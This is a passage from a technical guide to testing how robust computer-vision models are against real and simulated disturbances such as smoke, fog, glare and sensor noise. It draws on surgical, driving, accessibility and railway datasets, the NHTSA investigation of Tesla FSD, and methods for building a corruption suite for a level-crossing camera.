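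They also filmed a replay against a plain black background to get the labels. Software outlined the instruments, which is easy against black, and people checked and corrected the outlines. The instruments are in the same place in every replay, so the outlines are also correct for the smoky version, where an annotator might not have been able to see their edges.

The dataset contains 17 motions of 300 frames each, filmed by a left and a right camera. Eleven are for training and contain only clean footage, three are for validation, and three are for the final test. The main score is the Dice coefficient,

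Dice = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of pixels that the model correctly marks as instrument, FP the number it marks wrongly and FN the number it misses. A model with 80 correct, 20 wrong and 20 missed pixels scores 160/200 = 0.8. The table gives the results of four networks trained only on clean footage, each averaged over five training runs.

| Network | Clean | New background | Bleeding | Smoke | Low light |
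|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet++ | 0.970 | 0.946 | 0.931 | 0.866 | 0.782 |
| nnU-Net | 0.970 | 0.945 | 0.752 | 0.884 | 0.678 |
| Mask2Former | 0.958 | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.867 | 0.741 |
| SegFormer | 0.935 | 0.903 | 0.710 | 0.812 | 0.797 |

Scores on clean footage predict these results poorly. UNet++ and nnU-Net tie on clean footage but differ by 0.18 under bleeding, and SegFormer scores lowest of the four on clean footage but highest in low light. Smoke and blood also caused different types of error. The networks sometimes mistook white patches of smoke for instruments, whereas they missed parts of instruments that were hidden by blood.

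A model can fail on a disturbed image because it never saw such images in training, or because the image no longer contains enough information. Ding and colleagues separated these causes by retraining two of the networks on disturbed footage. UNet++ then scored 0.966 on smoke, almost as high as on clean footage, so unfamiliarity had caused nearly all of its loss. In low light, retraining raised UNet++ from 0.782 to 0.940, recovering 84% of the loss, but raised Mask2Former only from 0.741 to 0.865, recovering 57%. Ding and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to lost visual information. This cannot fully explain Mask2Former's gap, because UNet++ did much better on the same images, and Mask2Former itself reached 0.910 when trained on all conditions together.

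A public competition in 2024 also used the dataset and received ten submissions. The rules allowed training only on the clean footage, but the organisers announced the types of disturbance in advance, and many teams imitated them. The team ICVS-2AI trained an image generator on 1,496 clear and 220 smoky frames from its own collection, and used it to add smoke to the training images. Its model scored 0.966 on footage with smoke, close to its score of 0.971 on clean footage. The team UBCRCL, which used synthetic fog, darkening and random occlusions, had the best score on footage with bleeding (0.942).

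Ding and colleagues report an average of 0.939 for the winners. That figure uses the best score in each of the three test conditions, so it combines scores from two models. Individually, ICVS-2AI averaged 0.930 and UBCRCL averaged 0.929.

Imitating a disturbance in training did not always work. The team SK darkened some of its training images, yet its model scored only 0.537 in real low light, below the 0.697 of an ordinary baseline. This may be because simply lowering brightness leaves out the sensor noise of a real dark image, but SK's model differed from the others in several ways, so this is only a guess. In a more controlled experiment, Ding and colleagues added simulated smoke, blood and darkness to UNet++'s training data. Its score rose from 0.866 to 0.942 in smoke and from 0.782 to 0.850 in low light, and hardly changed under bleeding.

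The robot and camera are arranged the same way in all three test motions, so the 1,800 test frames per condition vary much less than one would expect from so many. The instruments move through free space without cutting anything, and vapour from a fog machine may not look or drift like surgical smoke. Because the teams knew what to prepare for, their scores are weak evidence of robustness to unannounced disturbances.

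### What a matched pair isolates

The replays form matched pairs, which are recordings that differ only in the disturbance. Let Yᵢ(0) be a model's score on scene i without the disturbance and Yᵢ(1) its score on the same scene with it. The average effect of the disturbance is then

effect = average over i of [ Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0) ].

Most collections of real images are unmatched. They contain a set A of disturbed scenes and a separate set B of clean ones, and the difference between the average scores has two parts:

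mean_A Y(1) − mean_B Y(0) = mean_A [ Y(1) − Y(0) ] + [ mean_A Y(0) − mean_B Y(0) ].

The first part is the effect of the disturbance on the scenes in A. The second is the difference that would exist between the two sets even in good conditions, because of the route, the camera or the objects in view. Suppose a model has 90% accuracy in a town and would have 80% on a coastal road, both in clear weather. If fog lowers its accuracy on the coastal road by 5 points, to 75%, then comparing the foggy road with the clear town suggests a loss of 15 points, 10 of which come from the difference between the two locations.

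Matching also reduces the number of scenes needed. If the clean and disturbed scores both have variance σ² across scenes and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimated effect is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n for n matched pairs, and 2σ²/n for n separate scenes in each condition. With ρ = 0.8, pairs give the same precision with a fifth as many scenes per condition. Here n counts independent scenes. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so the effective n for the final test of SegSTRONG-C is closer to 3 than to 1,800.

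Ding and colleagues also ran an unmatched test on videos of real operations from the CholecTrack20 dataset. The YOLOv11 detector scored 0.761 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on all the test frames, 0.736 on those with bleeding only and 0.738 on those with smoke only. They say the loss was small because the training videos also contained blood and smoke. This is plausible, especially given their retraining experiment, but smoky frames may also happen to show instruments that are easier to detect.

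Matched pairs give better evidence that a disturbance causes failures, but they do not measure how often a model fails in use. Fog at a harbour may come with wet surfaces, switched-on lamps and fewer boats, all of which can change the failure rate. Ordinary foggy recordings from the same harbour include these circumstances, so they are better than pairs for estimating that rate, as long as they are typical of the fog there.

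### Photographing the same picture under many camera settings

Pairs are also useful for testing the camera. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a large screen in a dark room and photographed the screen with a real camera. They switched two ceiling lamps on or off and varied the camera's aperture, shutter speed and ISO, which sets how sensitive the camera is to light. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 photographs. Its test half covers 27 manual combinations of camera settings and includes five automatic-exposure shots of each picture under each lamp condition.

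| Model | Original images | Automatic exposure | Average of manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.3% | 62.0% | 66.2% | 86.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

The last column can be used to check whether photographing a screen lowers accuracy whatever the settings. With the best setting, ResNet-50 loses only about 6 points and DINOv2-g less than 1, so most of the loss elsewhere comes from exposure. The average over the manual settings is harder to interpret, because Baek and colleagues found that some of the photographs had lost essential features.

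The pairs also show that the effect of lighting depends on the camera settings. Under automatic exposure, switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points, depending on the model. With some manual settings, the change was as large as 18.2 points. Accuracy measured in one lighting condition may therefore be a poor predictor of accuracy with the same camera setting in another.

Baek and colleagues then fine-tuned ResNet-50 with different training images and tested it on matching subsets of ImageNet-C and ImageNet-ES.

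| Training images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|
| Cropped, resized and flipped | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| The same, with basic colour changes | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| The same, with AugMix and DeepAugment | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Cropped, resized and flipped, half of them from ImageNet-ES | 51.8% | 55.8% |

AugMix and DeepAugment, two strong augmentation methods, raised accuracy on the synthetic corruptions of ImageNet-C by almost 6 points but lowered it by 1.3 points on real photographs. The drop is too small to show that the methods do harm. It does show that a clear gain on ImageNet-C may not carry over to images from a real camera, which is consistent with Mintun and colleagues' work on augmentations. Training on real variations in exposure helped more on ImageNet-ES, though the test images came from the same camera and room as the training images.

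A screen emits light, whereas most objects only reflect it. Baek and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, and a second team that included Baek addressed it in a new dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), a later paper that uses both datasets, the new one replaces the monitor with printed images and increases the number of lighting conditions from two to six. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on both datasets in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*.

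| Camera setting | Screen | Non-luminous objects |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| Average of manual settings | 65.6% | 21.4% |
| Best single setting, chosen with hindsight | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Setting with the most confident prediction | 85.6% | 59.8% |

Automatic exposure did worse than a random manual setting with the screen but better without it. The bright screen in a dark room may therefore partly explain its poor result in the first dataset. The datasets also differ in lighting, so the drop from 59.8% to 34.2% may not be due entirely to the change of objects. In both datasets, however, a well-chosen setting did much better than automatic exposure.

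The last row comes from a control method that photographs a scene with several settings and keeps the image on which the model is most confident. The method needs no retraining, but Baek and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated model can be confident and wrong. An engineer who tests a model with one fixed exposure could miss this easy way to improve it.

### Streets in good and bad weather

Testers cannot repeat a street recording exactly, because traffic changes and they cannot control the weather. *ACDC* (2021), the dataset of adverse driving conditions that supplied the real-world scores in Agnihotri and colleagues' comparison, comes close by including recordings of the same places in both adverse and normal conditions. The normal images also helped with labelling, since people and software can make out a scene more easily in good light.

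The two recordings in each of these pairs show the same place but different cars and pedestrians. The camera was also behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow, but in front of it at night and in normal conditions. A lower score in rain can therefore come from rain in the air, water on the glass or the glass itself. The night pairs do not have this problem. For a camera that always sits behind a windscreen, a better pair would have glass in both recordings.

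Two other choices make *ACDC* useful for comparing conditions but unsuitable for estimating how often a model fails. Each recording contains only one kind of adverse condition, which keeps fog separate from darkness but excludes scenes such as a snowy night. *ACDC* also includes only the stretches where the condition was intense. A model's average score in *ACDC* fog therefore reflects its performance in thick fog, although drivers may encounter light mist far more often.

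Agnihotri and colleagues did not use the pairs, so the routes and cameras in their comparison differed along with the weather. This affects the size of the measured performance drop more than the correlation across models, because all the models face the same change. Comparing the foggy *ACDC* images with the normal ones from the same places would better isolate the drop in a segmentation model's performance caused by fog itself.

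### Photographs taken by blind people

Photographs from a real service can contain disturbances that the designers of a staged test did not think of. In *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People*, Bafghi and Gurari used pictures that blind people took with their phones and shared with remote helpers to learn about their surroundings. The resulting dataset, VizWiz-Classification, has 8,900 images and covers 200 of the ImageNet categories.

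Earlier projects had asked five people to describe each picture and note its flaws. Bafghi and Gurari counted a flaw when at least two of the five had noted it, which gave them labels for 7,147 images. The table shows how common each flaw is among these images, and how much less accurate 100 ImageNet models are, on average, on images with that flaw than on clean images.

| Flaw | Images | Share | Loss of accuracy |
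|---|---|---|---|
| Poor framing | 3,755 | 53% | 7.5 points |
| Blur | 2,528 | 35% | 6.0 points |
| Rotation | 1,112 | 16% | 14.6 points |
| Too bright | 320 | 4% | 11.1 points |
| Too dark | 287 | 4% | 5.3 points |
| Obscured view | 169 | 2% | 17.5 points |

ImageNet-C has no test for poor framing or rotation, which are the first and third most common flaws here. A person who cannot see the screen cannot easily centre an object or hold the phone level, and a designer of generic tests might overlook this. The flaws also occur together. The 5,193 flawed images have 8,171 flaws in total, or about 1.6 per image, whereas SegSTRONG-C and ACDC each present one disturbance at a time.

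However, the losses come from comparing unmatched photographs. Blurred and clean photographs show different objects in different rooms, and a rotated photograph may also be blurred. Bafghi and Gurari caution that the estimates for obscured, dark and bright images rest on few examples.

The clean and flawed groups also overlap. Bafghi and Gurari count 3,949 clean and 5,193 flawed images, a total of 9,142, but only 7,147 images have labels. At least 1,995 images are therefore in both groups, presumably because two people saw a flaw and two others saw none. These images bring the two averages closer together, so the overall loss of 10.3 points between the groups probably understates the difference between clearly good and clearly bad photographs.

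Image content affects accuracy more than image quality does in this dataset. Accuracy was about 36 points lower on VizWiz-Classification than on ImageNet, and still 31.6 points lower on the clean images alone. An engineer who attributed the whole drop to image quality might buy a better camera when the model needed training on household objects.

Average accuracy on the flawed photographs was only 9.5 points lower than on ImageNet-C. This may be a coincidence rather than a sign that the synthetic test is nearly realistic, since ImageNet-C is hard because of its corruptions and VizWiz-Classification largely because of its content. Across 90 models, a gain of 10 points on ImageNet-C went with a gain of only 5.6 points on the flawed photographs, and only 4.2 points for blur. The 60 models with special training for robustness did no better on VizWiz-Classification than their ImageNet accuracy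 predicted, while models with more training data exceeded the prediction by 3.7 points. Bafghi and Gurari suspect that the special training is too closely fitted to synthetic corruptions, but they did not test this.

### What curation removes

Even images from real use are filtered before they become a test set. Bafghi and Gurari started with 39,189 photographs and kept only those for which at least two of each photograph's five descriptions named one of the chosen objects. Photographs too poor for anyone to recognise the object are therefore likely to be missing. This suits a test of recognition, but the test set can't show how often the camera produces unusable images.

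*Rail-5k* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) collected pictures of railway tracks from cameras on inspection cars, and railway experts marked the defects in 1,100 of them. Before the labelling, the researchers removed images with shadows or overexposure on the rail, and they drew the test set from the rest. Its scores therefore don't measure how well a model detects defects under these conditions, although the inspection cars' cameras had recorded both.

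The dataset also contains several thousand unlabelled, unselected images with unknown corruptions. Zhang and colleagues show examples in which a detector reports many defects that are not there, but nobody can calculate an error rate from these images until experts label them. A site building its own test set would do better to label a random sample that includes the bad images, and to mark those in which even an expert cannot tell whether the rail is damaged. The share of such images matters because an inspector would have to examine those stretches of track another way.

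### Crashes in fog, dust and glare

Accident records come from actual failures, some with severe consequences. In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into crashes in reduced visibility involving Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD uses only cameras to perceive the road, and the driver must supervise it. A separate degradation detection system is meant to recognise when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

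NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes investigators reviewed, Tesla's system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Investigators found more crashes in similar conditions when they reviewed Tesla's responses. In each of these additional crashes, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

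In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and will examine six more incidents. The analysis was still under way on 2 July 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla for more data by 12 August in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). NHTSA has therefore raised a concern about a possible defect but has not established that one exists.

The crashes suggest that the timing of the warning matters, which an ordinary corruption benchmark would not measure. A test on foggy images only shows whether a model still finds the car ahead. NHTSA asks how much time passes between the onset of an obscuring condition, its detection, the alert to the driver and the system's disengagement. Measuring these intervals requires video in which visibility falls gradually, rather than single foggy frames. The 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C also leave out glare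 and airborne dust, which NHTSA names along with fog.

Nine crashes do not give a failure rate, because the number of miles FSD drove in reduced visibility is unknown. Nine crashes in 10 million miles would be 0.9 per million miles, while nine in a billion would be 0.009. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, which would show how far FSD drove in total but not how far it drove in fog or glare.

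The crash count is uncertain too. Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. A list of crashes also leaves out every case in which the driver noticed the danger and took over in time. Those cases may be far more common, and they would reveal the same weakness of the cameras.

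The records also cannot establish what would have happened in clear air. A driver's inattention may have contributed to a crash, and FSD might have missed the same vehicle on a clear day. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that a later update to the degradation detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes, but it was judging individual cases after the event, without a second drive for comparison.

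A staged test can compare how a system performs with and without a disturbance. A tester can drive towards a stationary dummy car on a closed track, once with the sun low ahead and once under an overcast sky, and record when the software detects the dummy and when it warns the driver. The choice of glare and a vehicle in the lane ahead comes from crash records. To estimate how often a condition leads to failure, an operator can log how long the system runs in each condition and save frames at random times, including uneventful ones. A collection of failures alone cannot show how often the same glare or dust caused no trouble.

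## How a corruption suite for one application is built

Recordings from a site contain only the disturbances that occurred during filming, and staged recordings contain only those their designers chose. Software can simulate many more conditions, including rare ones, on the same clean images. To build a suite for one application, a team states the deployment domain, lists possible disturbances, chooses a model to generate each one and sets limits on the model's parameters. The team then corrects the labels, adds plausible combinations of disturbances and removes redundant items. Finally, it documents the suite and holds part of it back.

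The following example, including all its figures, is invented to illustrate these steps. A fixed camera on a mast films a railway level crossing 10 to 50 metres away, and a detector must report any person on the tracks once the barriers have closed. Lamps light the crossing at night, and the camera sends compressed video to a signal box by radio.

### Stating the deployment domain

*CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues) distinguishes a vision system's intent, meaning its goals, from its domain, meaning the conditions in which it should work robustly. At the crossing, the intent is to detect people standing, walking or lying on the tracks. The domain includes rain, snow, darkness with the lamps on, and fog down to a visibility of 50 metres. It excludes a lens completely covered in ice and a camera that has turned on its mast.

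The excluded conditions need tests too, because they can still happen. *WildDash* (Zendel, Honauer and colleagues) has a hidden test set with 141 driving scenes that fit the task and 15 images that do not, including an upside-down street, a black frame with an error message and an aquarium. A good system should mark these 15 images as invalid or lower its confidence, instead of reporting roads and cars. An equivalent test for the crossing would use images from iced-over or misaligned cameras. The correct response would be a fault alarm, and the results would be scored separately from the detector's error rate.

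The choice of clean images also affects which failures the suite can detect. In the driving simulations of *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, some cars reached their destination with a completely black camera image because the way ahead was straight and clear. Similarly, a crossing detector that never reports anyone is right on every empty frame. The team therefore needs many images of people, at all distances and in different postures, and should score the empty frames separately to test for false alarms.

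### Listing disturbances with guide words

A hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) is a method from the chemical industry for finding what could go wrong in a system. Analysts divide the system into parts, list the properties of each part, and combine every property with guide words such as "no", "more" or "other than". They then work out what each combination could mean and what harm might follow.

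Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied the method to computer vision. They divided the vision process into seven parts: the light sources, the medium the light passes through, single objects, interactions between objects, the camera's optics, its electronics, and the algorithm. Pairing the 52 properties of these parts with 17 guide words gives 884 combinations. The work took nine experts a year, according to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger. The table shows the method applied to the crossing.

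| Part | Property | Guide word | Meaning at the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light sources | Number | Less | A lamp has failed, so part of the track is dark |
| Light sources | Position | In front of | A train's headlamp shines into the lens |
| Light sources | Intensity | Temporal periodic | Flickering lamps make some frames darker than others |
| Medium | Transparency | Less | Fog hides people at the far end |
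| Electronics | Exposure | Less | A short exposure leaves dark clothing without detail |

The experts published 947 entries in 2015, and the later annotated version of the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* has 1,470. There are fewer separate hazards than entries, because four entries describe different effects of the same light source in front of the camera, many refer to another entry, and a few contain only the word "MISSING".

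Most entries do not apply to any given task. For stereo vision, which estimates distance from two cameras, six experts reduced the 947 entries to 289 relevant ones. They then searched three standard test sets for these hazards. KITTI contained the most, with 76 of the 289. Zendel (2023), in *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, likewise concludes that existing stereo datasets focus on standard situations.

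To check whether the listed hazards cause errors, the researchers marked them in the images and ran six stereo algorithms. The error rate in the marked areas was 1.05 to 2.23 times the rate over the whole image, depending on the algorithm and dataset. The checklist therefore leads people to difficult areas. It is less clear how much the checklist adds to expertise, because no second group of experts marked difficult areas without it.

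Guide words also don't indicate how likely an entry is. One entry describes a light source moving fast enough to cause relativistic effects, far faster than any train. Deleting entries by a general rule can remove relevant ones. For tests on single images, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, kept 954 of the 1,470 entries, removing those that involve time, the algorithm or the number of cameras. At the crossing, this rule would remove flickering lamps, although the detector receives video and may be sensitive to them.

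### Listing component failures

A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the equipment instead. Engineers list how each component can fail and trace the effect on the system's output. In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci applied this method to a vehicle camera, which they divided into lens, body, colour filter, sensor and image signal processor. For each of the 26 failures they identified, they recorded the component, its input, its output and the effect. They recorded condensation twice because it alters the image when it forms on the lens but can stop the camera from producing an image when it forms inside the body.

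An FMEA normally ranks failures by their probability and severity. Ceccarelli and Secci lacked the reference data to rate these credibly, so they simulated the failures and measured their effects. They merged failures that look alike, such as dirt on the lens and dust on the sensor, and left out those that are very rare, produce no image or have no single typical appearance. Fifteen failures remained, in 130 configurations. The table shows the average precision of two car detectors on KITTI. Missed cars and false detections both lower this score.

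| Simulated failure | FastBox | SqueezeDet+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 89% |
| Dirt, average of 36 patterns | 86% | 88% |
| Scratches, average of 16 patterns | 83% | 87% |
| Raindrops, average of 5 patterns | 71% | 74% |
| Flare | 60% | 57% |
| Colour fringes, weaker level without blur | 23% | 53% |

This order is hard to predict from the names alone, so a team should not shorten its list by intuition. Scores also varied widely around the averages from one pattern to another. FastBox scored from 38% to 87% with raindrops, depending on which of the five overlays was used, so one picture of a wet lens is not enough to test for rain at the crossing.

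An FMEA for a camera at a fixed site can also cover a swaying mast, failed lamps and data lost on the radio link. The team could find these cases with guide words too, but a parts list makes it harder to forget a component.

### Asking a language model: DeepBench

DeepBench, a software framework, automates part of the selection. For *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025), Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o a short description of an application and a fixed list of 16 image operations, and asked it to pick the useful ones. They did this ten times for each of six domains: medical images, driving, manufacturing, faces, satellite images and handheld photographs of food. An operation entered the suite if a majority of the ten runs picked it.

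GPT-4o consistently chose brightness, contrast and rotation across the domains, and it added clouds for satellite images. To check that its choices were plausible, Koddenbrock and colleagues listed operations that should obviously be included or excluded in each domain. For example, rain should be included for driving but not for medical images. GPT-4o broke none of these rules. A follow-up, *Domain-Specific Robustness Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, compared eleven language models. Three, including GPT-4o, broke no rules, and Mistral-8x7B broke the most. Larger models were not consistently better.

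These checks are not very demanding. In the 2025 experiment, GPT-4o ran at temperature 0, which makes its answers nearly repeatable, so agreement among ten runs is unsurprising. The rules cover only 38 of the 96 pairs of operation and domain, and only eight rules forbid anything.

The fixed list is a more serious limitation for the crossing, since it lacks fog, lens dirt and compression. The model is also prompted for "augmentation recommendations", which are changes that would help in training but may not be disturbances a camera will produce. For instance, GPT-4o recommended mirroring faces to make the dataset more diverse, but mirroring is not a typical camera fault.

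Even a better list and prompt would only produce plausible choices, which do not show what actually occurs at the site. A language model can suggest fog for a level crossing, but without site records it cannot determine whether fog occurs there on two days a year or sixty, or that spiders spin webs across this lens every autumn. Its suggestions are useful for finding gaps in a list, but the team still has to check them against evidence such as the following.

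| Disturbance | Evidence of occurrence | How to generate it |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | Visibility readings from a nearby weather station | Fog formula with measured distances |
| Noise at night | Exposure and gain settings in the camera's log | Random photon counts and electronic noise |
| Dirt, snow or webs on the glass | Cleaning records and random frames | Photographed overlays |
| Headlamp glare | Night recordings | Real recordings, or flare placed at the lamp |
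| Lost video data | Error counts from the radio link | Deleting parts of the compressed stream |

Koddenbrock and colleagues used their suites to compare three models that match images with text. CLIP had a lower mCE than SigLIP and ALIGN in all six domains. In the follow-up, which added LLaVA and Gemma, no model was best in every domain.

DeepBench can also run without labels. For an image x, a model f and K random settings θ₁ to θ_K of a corruption c, the label-flip probability is approximately

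FP(x) = (number of k for which f(c(x, θₖ)) ≠ f(x)) / K.

If a model changes its answer on 3 of 20 corrupted versions of an image, its label-flip probability for that image is 0.15. In the follow-up, label-flip probability had a correlation of about −0.90 with accuracy across models, domains and corruptions, and Koddenbrock and colleagues call it a reliable proxy.

However, the flip rate only measures consistency. If the crossing detector misses a crouching person in clear air and again in fog, that does not count as a flip. The 2025 results for driving show that this can matter when comparing models. Relative to CLIP, ALIGN had an mCE of 1.05 but a flip rate of 0.91, and SigLIP had 1.09 and 0.88. CLIP was therefore the best of the three by errors and the worst by flips. Flips can help a team find images worth labelling, but a safety decision requires labels.

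### Generating fog

ImageNet-C adds fog without regard to distance, which may be one reason why it predicted performance in real fog so poorly in Agnihotri and colleagues' comparison. A standard optical model gives the brightness I of each pixel in fog as

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−β·d).

J is the pixel's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, and d is the distance from the camera to the object. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, and β sets the density of the fog. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2017) used this model to add fog to street photographs.

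Meteorologists define visibility, V, as the distance at which t has fallen to 0.05. Solving exp(−β·V) = 0.05 gives V = 2.996/β, so β is about 3 divided by the visibility. A visibility of 100 metres gives a β of about 0.03 per metre.

Suppose a person's coat and the ground just behind it differ by 51 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. Both are at nearly the same distance, so the fog multiplies both brightnesses by the same t and adds the same A·(1 − t) to each, which reduces the difference to 51·t.

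| Distance | t at 100 m visibility | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.74 | 38 steps |
| 30 m | 0.41 | 21 steps |
| 50 m | 0.22 | 11 steps |

A uniform overlay cannot reproduce this because it uses one t for the whole picture. With t = 0.48, halfway between the values at 10 and 50 metres, the difference is about 24 steps everywhere, which is too small for nearby people and more than twice the correct value at the far end of the crossing. The test would be too easy where real fog makes people hardest to see.

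The formula requires the distance from the camera to the scene at every pixel. Sakaridis and colleagues calculated distances from pairs of photographs, but the results had errors and large holes. They filled the holes by dividing the image into small patches, treating each patch as a plane, and copying planes from similar patches nearby. Finally, they smoothed the transmittance t without blurring it across object edges.

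This extra work had a small but measurable benefit. Sakaridis and colleagues trained a segmentation network on their synthetic fog and tested it on 101 real foggy photographs. Its mIoU was 37.8%, compared with 36.2% when they filled the holes with the nearest known distance and 34.9% without any fog training. This shows that better distances make better training images, which is only indirect evidence that they make better tests. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) avoided the holes by adding fog to computer-generated streets with exact distances. The paper describes the result as far more realistic, but bases this on visual inspection.

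A fixed camera makes distances easier to estimate. The team can survey the crossing once with a laser scanner, then infer a person's distance from where their feet touch the ground.

The formula also assumes evenly spread fog and a constant A, which is generally valid only in daylight. At night, fog glows around lamps and headlights, so the team needs another model or real recordings for the hours when lamps light the crossing. Sunny photographs are also unsuitable because their hard shadows remain visible in the artificial fog. Sakaridis and colleagues kept only overcast scenes in which their software had taken A from the sky, which left 550 of 3,475 finely labelled images.

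### Generating sensor noise

A common shortcut for noise is to add random values of the same spread to every pixel. In a real sensor, the spread depends on the amount of light. The number of photons N that reach a pixel varies randomly around its average λ with a variance of λ (a Poisson distribution), and the electronics add noise e with a variance of σ². The reading is

y = g·N + e,

where g is the amplification. Its average is g·λ and its variance g²·λ + σ², so the ratio of signal to noise is g·λ/√(g²·λ + σ²). With g = 1 and σ = 5, this ratio is 31 for a pixel that receives 1,000 photons on average and only 3 for one that receives 20.

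In *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) imitate low light by darkening the image and then adding both kinds of noise. However, their method starts from a finished photograph, in which the camera's software has already suppressed noise and adjusted the brightness. If the crossing's camera can save raw sensor readings, the team should add the noise to those and then run the camera's processing.

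### Using the geometry of the scene

Kar and colleagues extend the use of distance to other effects. Seventeen of their 20 corruptions depend on the three-dimensional scene. To imitate the blur from a moving camera, they turn the photograph into a cloud of points in space, move a virtual camera along a path, fill the gaps that appear behind objects, and combine the views. Nearby objects blur more than distant ones, as they do from a moving car. For defocus, they split the scene into layers by distance, blur each layer according to its distance from the plane in focus, and recombine the layers.

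Most datasets contain no distances, so Kar and colleagues also tried a network that estimates them from a single photograph. They made 1,280 corrupted images, once with estimated distances and once with true ones, and a test model's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.79. They also compared 200 of their defocused images with versions made in Adobe After Effects, a commercial program for visual effects. The correlation was 0.80, higher than for ordinary defocus blur. Both sets of images are synthetic, so they could be similar and still differ from the blur of a real lens.

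More geometry is not always necessary. Wind mostly tilts the crossing's camera, and a small tilt moves near and far objects by about the same number of pixels, so a uniform blur is good enough. A running person is different, because only the person blurs. The length of the blur in pixels is approximately

F·v·T/d,

where F is the focal length in pixels, v the speed across the view, T the exposure time and d the distance. With F = 1,000, a speed of 4 metres per second and an exposure of 1/50 second, the blur is 8 pixels at 10 metres and 1.6 pixels at 50. Here the software has to cut out the person, blur them and paste them back.

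Thomas and colleagues' camera-tracking tests showed that greater realism does not guarantee a better prediction. The team should compare each generator with a few real recordings from the site, especially for the disturbances it considers most dangerous.

### Bounding the parameters

Koddenbrock and colleagues describe the purpose of a suite with a distribution p(θ | D), which gives the probability of each parameter setting θ in a domain D. With m labelled images and K random settings from this distribution, the estimated error rate is

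(number of wrong answers on the m·K corrupted images) / (m·K).

The error rate measured on the suite for a given corruption approximates the error rate under that corruption in use only if each setting is as common in the suite as at the site and the generated images resemble real ones. A team with too few records to estimate how often each setting occurs can at least set limits on the range of settings.

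Physical units make these limits easier to justify. Fog by definition reduces visibility to less than 1 kilometre, so β starts at 0.003 per metre. The crossing's domain ends at a visibility of 50 metres, where β is 0.06 per metre. The camera's longest permitted exposure limits motion blur, and the lowest bit rate of the radio link limits compression. Dividing these ranges into severity levels requires image measurements and human trials.

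A limit on severity should also ensure that the correct answer can still be determined from the image. Ceccarelli and Secci varied brightness from a completely black image to an almost white one. At the crossing, the correct answer can't be determined from a black frame, so that frame belongs with the tests of the fault alarm.

### Correcting the labels

Software that adds noise or light fog usually copies the old labels. If a corruption moves, crops or hides objects, the copied labels can be wrong, as with ImageNet-C's elastic transform. Suppose a lens distortion shifts a person 5 pixels to the side while the reference box stays in place. Detection tests compare boxes by their overlap, measured as intersection over union. For a box of width w and a sideways shift s, the overlap is

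(w − s)/(w + s).

After the distortion, the original box still has an 88% overlap with the correct box for a person 80 pixels wide, but only 60% for a distant person 20 pixels wide. KITTI requires 70% for cars. Under that threshold, the test would count a perfect detection of the distant person as a miss, and the detector would seem weak at long range. To avoid this, the software must apply the same distortion to the person's outline and draw a new box around the result.

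Changing the image size can also distort a benchmark's scores. To simulate a failure to combine the sensor's colour values, Ceccarelli and Secci doubled the height and width of the image. Several detectors then scored 0%, and another crashed. Ceccarelli and Secci link these results to the larger image, so the scores do not measure robustness to the colour fault alone.

If a crop leaves only a person's hand at the edge of the picture, or an occlusion such as snow on the lens covers part of the track, the team must decide whether the detector still has to report the person or the track. Kar and colleagues can calculate from the 3D scene what share of an object's pixels is hidden. In one of their tests, a model's segmentation of refrigerators stayed the same until half of the object was hidden, whereas its segmentation of couches got worse more steadily. A limit on the hidden share that suits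 one kind of object may therefore not suit another.

If the snow hides a person completely, the label file should record that a person is present at the crossing but not visible in the image. The detector's score can then leave out the hidden person, and the safety analysis can still count the case as one in which the camera could not capture the person.

Dense fog has the same effect without moving anything. Sakaridis and colleagues copied the clear-weather labels to all their fog densities, down to a visibility of 50 metres. At that visibility, a person 100 metres away in the coat from the earlier example would differ from the background by 0.1 brightness steps, which disappears when rounded to whole steps. At the far end of the crossing, 50 metres away, the difference would be 2.5 steps, which a little noise could hide. People should check whether they can still see anyone in the images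 at this density before the team counts misses as errors.

### Combining disturbances in the right order

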